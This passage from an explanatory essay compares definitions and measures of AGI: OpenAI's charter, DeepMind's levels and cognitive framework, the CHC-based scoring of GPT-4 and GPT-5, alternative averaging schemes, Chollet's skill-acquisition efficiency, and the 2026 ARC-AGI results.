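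Google DeepMind has itself used more than one standard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This suits a test of faculties such as memory and reasoning, but it means "human-level" no longer implies professional skill. At the other extreme, one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires a machine to do everything cognitive "better than the smartest humans". A Competent AGI, in the middle of this range, would already be broader than any individual person, whether or not humans count as general, because nobody is a median lawyer, chemist, translator and accountant all at once.

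The choice of tasks is just as important, and the largest difference is whether a test counts single tasks or whole jobs. A system that diagnoses better than most doctors has mastered one task, but doctors also examine people, persuade frightened patients to have surgery and notice when a referral letter hasn't arrived. Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the system adds nothing to that fraction until it can also do the rest of a doctor's job. A benchmark of separate cognitive tasks, however, gives it full credit for the diagnoses.

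Recent scores are uneven in a similar way. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% on computer use (OSWorld 2.0) and 41.4% on workflow automation (AutomationBench). An advocate and a sceptic could each accurately cite one of these scores to support their view. The scores are not percentiles of skilled adults, so they do not show where Astra belongs on the DeepMind grid.

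### Reliability, cost and supervision

Saying that a system "can" do a task may mean that it did the task once, or that it does it nearly every time. Suppose a doctor makes 200 decisions a week and a system has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If its errors are independent, the chance of a week without one is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Doctors make mistakes too, but they catch many of them before they cause harm. A test that marks one decision at a time would not measure this difference.

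*AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, published by The Argument in March 2026, reports results from a benchmark called APEX. The latest models at the time completed 66% of medical tasks and 78% of legal ones when each task was a fixed sequence of steps. When agents had to move between several applications and complicated files, the best succeeded about 25% of the time, or 40% when allowed several attempts. They failed most often because they lost track of the task as their own actions changed the environment. Models have improved since, so the gap between the two kinds of test matters more here than the scores. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and repeated attempts are acceptable for code that someone can check but not for surgery.

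Definitions of AGI rarely mention cost. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost, and treats the second as more relevant to job losses. A system that matched the best diagnostician in the country for $50,000 a patient would be human-level only in the first sense. Morris and colleagues would have to count it, because they require potential rather than deployment. It is unclear whether the system "outperforms humans" at economically valuable work in the charter's sense, since a hospital would lose money on every case. Speed matters too, and Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it alongside correctness, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

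The definitions differ most clearly on autonomy. The charter makes it a condition of AGI, while Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They hold that greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but that people may still choose less.

A system could be better than most doctors at diagnosis, and comparably good at most other short cognitive tasks, but unable to work unsupervised for a week. It would fail the employment test for most jobs. It would also fail the charter's definition, because it isn't highly autonomous, and Hassabis's, because people can keep a plan on track for a week. On the DeepMind grid it could still be a Competent or even an Expert AGI, since a week of independent work would be one failed task among many. But if the testers used week-long projects as their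 tasks, it would fail nearly all of them. Long tasks can therefore make autonomy a requirement even when a definition doesn't mention it. METR's working definition has this effect because it includes projects that last for months.

"Highly autonomous" is also vague. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy, a system at the fourth level can do all its tasks independently in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing it in others, and a system at the fifth needs no oversight. They consider the fifth level undesirable unless the system is well contained, limited in what it can do and robustly aligned with human aims. The more charitable reading of the charter's phrase is the fourth level, because the fifth would make OpenAI's goal a system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would advise against building in most cases.

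### Physical work

Nilsson plainly meant to include manual labour. About nine of the 22 occupations in the sample that Foresight Institute reproduces are mainly physical, including farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer. A machine without a body could therefore do at most 13 of the 22, or 59%. Four more, such as tour guide and retail salesperson, usually need someone to be present, and excluding them leaves nine, or 41%. So whether even a perfect disembodied worker could do "most" of these jobs depends on whether those four must be done in person.

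The charter's wording does not exclude physical work, much of which is economically valuable. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is evidence of the company's priorities more than of what the charter means. Morris and colleagues themselves leave out physical tasks because robotics seemed to lag behind, though they allow that learning some cognitive skills may require a body. Excluding physical tasks makes the employment test less interesting, because a machine that can explain how to repair an engine but cannot repair one can do only part of a mechanic's job.

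### When the work itself changes

Another problem with the charter's definition is that the economy changes in response to machines. According to The Argument, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The machines had taken over much of the tellers' old work, such as counting notes, but tellers now spent more time on customers and on selling services, and the machines did little of that work.

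A system could meet a definition based on "most economically valuable work" and later stop meeting it because its own success lowered the price of the work it does. Suppose an economy pays 60 for clerical work and 40 for care. A machine takes over the clerical work, competition cuts the price of that work to 6, and the former clerks find new work worth 50. At the old prices, the machine does 60% of the valuable work. At the new prices, it does 6 out of 96, or about 6%, although it has lost none of its abilities.

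The best reply is to fix a date. The test could be whether machines outperform people at most of the work that people were paid for in 2018, weighted by 2018 wages, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Nilsson's list of occupations already works this way. Fixing the date keeps the definition from changing, but it also means the definition slowly becomes outdated, since a machine might do everything that people did for a living in 2018 and still be useless in the jobs that came later.

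Another reply draws on Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work*, which argues that many of the new jobs will also be open to automation, which could leave no net gain in employment. If so, a sufficiently broad machine would take up new work as it appeared, and changes in the set of jobs would matter less. But this is a forecast about the economy, and it cannot solve the problem with the definition. It does suggest that, besides using the dated list, it would be useful to test the machine on some occupations that did not exist on the chosen date.

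Ernest Davis, in a contribution for the OECD, raises a difficulty that fixing a date doesn't resolve. New technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Restaurants, for instance, use machines that spray dishes with hot water and that a person has to load, rather than robots that wash dishes at a sink. It is therefore unclear whether a machine now performs the job of dishwasher. A machine could also radically change a profession without ever matching a human member of it.

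### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026

OpenAI's charter still contains the 2018 definition, but the company's leaders seldom rely on it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define the term. He also writes about putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economically valuable work.

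OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by welcoming his audience to the AGI era. According to the blog Tech Trenches, which cites Axios, he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that no contract depended on it any more, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had. The launch materials did not show how Astra met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. According to the AGI Society, Brockman told another interviewer that he personally thought "we're there".

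Hassabis says he has been more consistent. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him in February: "My definition of AGI has never changed." Responding to Sam Altman's suggestion that the world had already passed AGI, he told Big Technology that AGI should not become a marketing term. However, Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports him as describing human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which is much easier to reach than human-level cognition across all of them. He has also proposed an "Einstein test", and if a machine has to match Einstein, "human-level" does not mean the level of an average adult. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his company described AGI as close when it launched an institute in September to debate the consequences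 of AGI. Less than two weeks earlier, Brockman had declared that AGI was already here.

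## Matching the profile of human cognitive abilities

Any definition based on human performance requires someone to decide which tasks count. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for more than a century in deciding which mental abilities an intelligence test should cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this work in psychology.

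Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The definition requires both breadth of ability (versatility) and level of ability (proficiency). It concerns cognitive abilities rather than job skills, so it includes general knowledge but not the specialised know-how of an accountant or a nurse. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AGI in their sense might still need training for most jobs, as an educated adult does.

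### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list of abilities comes from *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory*, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating nonsense words, but are no better than others at geometry, then the digit and word tests probably draw on a shared ability.

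Decades of such studies have produced a hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, are at the bottom. About 16 broad ones, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, are above them, and the statistical factor g is at the top. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have followed this scheme, openly or not, since around 2000.

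Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the broad ones and leave out movement and touch. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts this explicit list with Google DeepMind's vaguer "wide range" of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, points out that with a fixed list, nobody can drop an ability after seeing a system fail at it without openly revising the definition. Physical tasks were dropped from other definitions much less openly.

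### How the scoring works

Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and an example task for each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
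| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
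| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and in many cases set a pass mark on an existing test, but they do not fix a set of questions. This lets anyone grade a model with the best tests available at the time, though two graders may arrive at different totals.

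Many of the points are all or nothing. The 2 points for common sense require more than 85% on one benchmark and more than 80% on another, so a model with 84% on the first gets none. A model earns 1 point for science if it gets the top grade in physics, chemistry or biology on the exams that American pupils take for university credit, and 2 points if it does so in two of them. It can therefore get full marks for science with the lowest grade in biology. A score of 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test earns all 3 points for writing.

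A total of 57% therefore means that GPT-5 earned 57% of the points, not that it answered 57% of the questions correctly or outperformed 57% of people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. A typical graduate would fall short of that, since many people with degrees could not get top grades in two sciences and also solve calculus problems.

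### The jagged profile of GPT-5

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's *jagged* because it includes full marks in some abilities and a zero in another. Much of the progress since GPT-4 came from the addition of image and audio processing, which GPT-4 lacked as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, 10 are for visual and auditory processing and another 2 are for working memory that involves images.

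In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) review the points that GPT-5 lost. (Adam Khoja is also an author of the definition.) GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, but it got only 3 of the 10 points for speed, because each of these skills is worth 1 point however fast the model is. It was too slow to earn the other 7, which are for skills such as reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. It lost 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval because it made things up. On a test of obscure facts, taken without internet access, it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions.

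The zero for long-term memory storage has a different cause. Developers stop changing a model's internal settings once training ends, so it doesn't keep what it learns in use. During a conversation it can refer back to the earlier text as a kind of working memory, but a new session starts without that text. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close all the other gaps but thought this one needed a breakthrough.

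The 57% score dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Newer models would very probably score higher, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores to represent the best models. GPT-6 Astra has results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, but the AGI Society noted, also in September, that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

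### From ten scores to one

Adding up the points is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. GPT-5's are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which total 570, so the mean is 57%. This method lets strengths offset weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine abilities and a zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a form of amnesia. They advise evaluators to publish the whole profile along with the total.

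A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is much stricter. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero, and would be even if GPT-5 had full marks in the other nine abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and uses a formula that covers a whole family of averages:

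AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it gives the score of the weakest ability. With p = 0.5, one averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which for GPT-5 is 49%. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the published total.)

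The argument against relying on the arithmetic mean is convincing, but the figure of 24% depends on arbitrary choices. If p ran from 0 to 1 instead, GPT-5's score would almost double. Fourati also has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number, because zero has no negative powers. This is the only reason GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in Fourati's results rather than 0, and a number a million times smaller would have made it 4%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. Fourati cites these results as support because they are much closer to 24% than to 58%, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

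Any measure that heavily penalizes zeros has two further problems. First, it is extremely sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would be 39%, while its arithmetic mean would barely change. Second, it depends on how abilities are divided. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that CHC theory has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval. Merging storage and retrieval gives GPT-5 20% for the combined ability and, with no change to the model, raises its arithmetic mean to 61% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

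Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice, which they made to reward breadth. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its abilities from CHC theory, but gives half of the total to sensing and movement and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A disembodied system with perfect reasoning could therefore score only 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't count movement at all. CHC theory is well supported as a description of people, but it doesn't determine how much each ability should count towards AGI.

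### Abilities that sustain one another

Reynolds objects to treating intelligence as a checklist. He thinks it resembles what philosophers of science call a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. The standard example is a biological species, whose members share many features because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. In people, cognitive abilities support one another. Someone whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by directing attention more carefully or by relying on long-term knowledge. An evaluator should therefore check both that a system has the abilities and that they last when conditions change.

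A single test can't show this. In Reynolds's example, a model scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems in a new session a day later. The published result would be 70%. He proposes three additional measures. The first compares the model's profile before and after a disturbance, such as a delay or the loss of a tool. The second checks whether the model still knows what someone taught it in an earlier session, without notes or other outside help. The third measures whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can try again.

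The measure of durable learning is the most useful of these, because a long conversation can hide a lack of such learning. The profile measure is flawed because it uses the correlation between the old and new scores, which reflects the shape of the profile but not its level. If every score fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect.

Reynolds also wants to give more weight to abilities more central to intelligence. His provisional weights, which draw on human test data and his view of which abilities depend on which, range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. They raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%. This increase is awkward for his argument, because he says that a system that cannot retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence, yet his weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%. A minimum score for each ability would solve the problem he describes, but better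 weights would not, because high scores on other abilities can make up for a missing one in any weighted average.

### Human tests on machines

A short intelligence test can reveal a good deal about a person because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern, since it scores full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. A test may therefore measure something different in a machine than it does in people.

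A person who can't count the r's in "raspberry" probably can't read, but a language model may fail the same question and still understand a novel. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and Burnell and colleagues link the models' trouble with spelling to this.

Reasoning tests can have a similar problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, an IQ test that involves completing patterns of shapes. When the models received the puzzles as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the puzzles' logic. GPT-5 may therefore have lost at least some of its reasoning points because of poor visual perception.

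The bias can also favour the machine. A pupil who gets the top grade in physics has rarely seen the questions before, but a model may have trained on them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones, and they make the exam points depend on checks for memorisation.

The tests still have some value, since a model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whatever the ability is called. But the evidence for CHC theory comes from people, so researchers who adapt the tests to machines need new evidence that each test measures the intended ability, and new evidence to support the pass marks. Jolakoski and colleagues, who combined GPT-5's scores into a figure of 54% of their human baseline, warn that this is not "a validated psychometric comparison" of human and machine intelligence.

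### Tools in place of memory

A person with a poor memory can keep a diary, but it is debatable whether a machine that does the same has made up for its weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues think it usually hasn't, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model without long-term memory may hold an entire software project in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task lasts weeks. A model may also search a database because it can't reliably recall facts, but they argue that a database is no substitute for a memory that develops with experience.

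Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about the cost and about long tasks, but both points concern how well a workaround works, and a better one could change them. If an AI with a good filing system remembered a client's preferences for a year and applied them without a reminder, it would be hard to explain why it still lacked long-term memory. They are also inconsistent about tools, since they turn off web search for questions about common sense but allow it for questions about current affairs.

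Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that a better harness would then make a model more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent, and that a question about a historical event would measure a system's ability to search the internet if it could look up the answer. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

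Speed raises a related difficulty because a faster chip can increase it without any change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on the hardware and the network, but they still want testers to measure it.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues' list also has ten items, which they call *faculties*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions, including the control of a body or robot), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Learning and metacognition have no category of their own in the earlier list. Mathematics, which makes up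 a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, is not a separate faculty.

The scoring differs more than the list of faculties does. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. In their scheme, a large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, and the machine's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The tasks would be private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check the results. The scheme has no total score, and a system below the human median in even one faculty counts as having a significant weakness, however well it does elsewhere.

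Requiring above-median performance in each of the ten faculties avoids the trade-offs of averaging across abilities, but someone must still decide how to weight the many tasks within each faculty. The standard is also higher than it appears. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (½ to the tenth power). They are related, so the real share must be larger, but it is still well below half.

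People's abilities are uneven partly because they peak at different ages. Jolakoski and colleagues cite research finding that mental speed peaks at about 18 or 19, working memory between 25 and 29, and accumulated knowledge between 60 and 70. Some abilities may also conflict. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, which also makes them poor long-term planners. A machine that beat the median in all ten faculties would have a more even profile than most people.

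So far the framework is a plan for testing, and Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance in real work.

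## Efficiency in learning new skills

Learning is one of the ten faculties on Google DeepMind's list. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks intelligence consists of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a skill is only the product of intelligence, so a machine can be extremely skilled without being intelligent.

Chollet finds two views of intelligence among the founders of AI. In 1968 Minsky defined the field as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy, in Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". OpenAI's charter is closer to Minsky's view because it defines AGI by whether a machine outperforms people, regardless of how it came to do so.

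### Buying skill with knowledge or data

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need the same abilities. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without them, and its developers learned how to build a chess machine but very little about human thought.

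Chollet describes two ways for a developer to obtain skill like this. One is to supply the knowledge in advance. For example, an engineer can do all the thinking needed to solve a puzzle from an IQ test, then write a program that just prints the answer.

The other way is to supply data. A table could pair millions of situations in a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With enough examples it can play any video game superbly, but each new game requires another table. More data raises its score without improving its ability to generalise, which depends entirely on how it measures similarity. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning systems worked much like this table, though he allowed that later ones might do better.

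### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three quantities. *Priors* are what the system knows about a task before it practises. *Experience* is the relevant new information it gets from practice. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered.

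He measures all three by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter measure the simplicity of environments. Take the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of it that the system's initial state already accounts for. Experience is the share that practice provides, added up step by step, so a lesson that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round a second time. Generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing from the shortest program that handles the practice situations alone. Leaving aside some weights and averages, the score for one task is

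skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in its scope.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and both reach a skill of 0.9. The generalization difficulty is 0.5, and each system starts with priors of 0.1. The first needs only a few hands (experience of 0.2), while the second needs many more (experience of 0.8). The first scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5, and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5. A card tournament would rank them equal, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent. A third system with the same skill, whose developer built in most of the strategy, has priors of 0.8 and experience of 0.1, so it also scores 0.5. If the test only repeats hands from the practice sessions, the generalization difficulty is zero and all three systems score zero.

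Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable and depends on the choice of reference machine, which he assumes to be fixed. He claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. Its practical use is as advice to test designers, who should control what the test-taker knows beforehand, limit practice, and set tasks that the developers have not seen.

### What changed across the three versions of ARC-AGI

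The ARC-AGI tests follow this advice. To control priors, Chollet uses only what psychologists call *Core Knowledge*, a set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. These are that objects hold together and do not vanish, that some of them pursue goals, that small numbers can be added and compared, and that things can be near, far, inside or outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real-world things such as cats. To limit experience, he gives each puzzle its own rule and shows only a few examples of it.

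On version 1 of ARC-AGI, from 2019, language models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public set of puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet's formula does not include computation, so using more of it gave developers another way to raise their scores.

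Version 2 appeared in March 2025 in the same format. ARC Prize chose puzzles that a program could not easily solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. People also find them harder, typically taking about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds, but ARC Prize (2025) checked that at least two people had solved each one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

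Version 3, which followed in March 2026, made a bigger change by becoming interactive. In the first two versions, the test-taker receives the examples and only has to find the rule. In version 3, an agent must produce its own examples by acting in a small turn-based game, so the test also covers exploration and planning.

The scoring also changed. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it used the median number of actions among those who finished as the baseline. An agent that needs more actions than the baseline is less efficient than a person. Counting actions is a reasonable substitute for measuring experience, because each action gives the agent one more observation of the game.

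### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on version 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly, which puzzled its developers because it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed long conversations to fit in its context window. With both enabled, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level in the official harness.

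GPT-6 Astra's scores in September, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserves reasoning, show the same gap at a much higher level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in the standard harness. The run with the other harness, called the *Provider Adapter*, was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Telling the model to think harder made a great difference in the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, every setting scored at least 96.7%. Astra's failures in the standard harness therefore look more like forgetting than like an inability to work out the rules. (Whether the harness counts as part of the system is a separate question.)

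In an adapter run, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figure excludes people who gave up, so they cannot have inflated it. Once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even after they could finish the games.

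Other developers soon caught up. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
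| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The near-perfect scores in the last column depend on harnesses that preserve reasoning. Faisal reports that in the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%.

ARC Prize did not treat even Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and turn-based puzzle games cover only a small sample of those skills.

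In 2025 ARC Prize also proposed a more practical criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This is weaker than it looks, because testers might stop finding such tasks while some still exist, though so far they are still finding them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

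### Whether training counts as prior knowledge

By the rules Chollet set out in 2019, Astra perhaps should not have taken the test. He wrote that nobody should use such a test for AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text and code before its first game. People also arrive with years of experience, often including video games. But a model that has seen thousands of puzzle games may have a good idea of what their designers tend to do, and so need fewer actions to work out a new one.

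Chollet's theory offers a possible defence, because it exempts priors about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects, which he regards as part of intelligence itself. If training taught Astra to explore well, that ability would count as part of its intelligence, whereas knowledge of what puzzle games are usually like would count among the priors in the denominator and lower its score. Chollet concedes that the line between the two is subjective, and counting actions inside the game can't show which of them gave Astra its advantage. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra learns efficiently given its training, but much weaker evidence about how efficiently the whole process, including training, turns data into skill.

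Some researchers work on that second kind of efficiency. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only the benchmark's thousand or so puzzles. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), that scored 35.69% on version 2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 350 times as many parameters, scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's results. The comparison is rough because the two models did not face the same set of puzzles, but they resemble the card players who reach similar skill from very different amounts of practice. The small networks can do only grid puzzles, so their average over any broad scope of tasks would be close to zero.

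Where a system keeps what it learns also matters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics card, without updating the model's weights on the test games. This would count as learning under Chollet's formula, since the agent gains a skill it lacked before, but not for Reynolds, who wants to know whether a model still has a skill the next day without notes.

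### Adaptation with limited resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system must work with limited memory and processing power, respond in real time, and accept problems that nobody prepared it for. A program that sorts a list by a method guaranteed to work is not intelligent by this definition because it already has the knowledge and resources it needs.

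Chollet's formula counts the information a system uses but not the computation, though he discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. In Wang's view, a machine that solves a puzzle by trying a billion rules shows less intelligence than one that has time to try only ten and chooses them well. The best machines still use a lot of resources, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one of its games would cost 0.067 cents as electricity.

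Michael Timothy Bennett's 2025 survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on the idea of adaptation and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. This demands more than learning assigned skills quickly, because a scientist must also decide what is worth finding out and which experiment would settle it, usually without enough money or time. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, since the agent has to experiment, but its designers gave every game a definite goal and fixed rules, and a scientist cannot count on having either.

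Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, keep the emphasis on adaptation but drop the word "general". They sort definitions by whether a machine must already do tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Their goal is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans cannot. It need not imitate people, and they expect specialised systems to do best.

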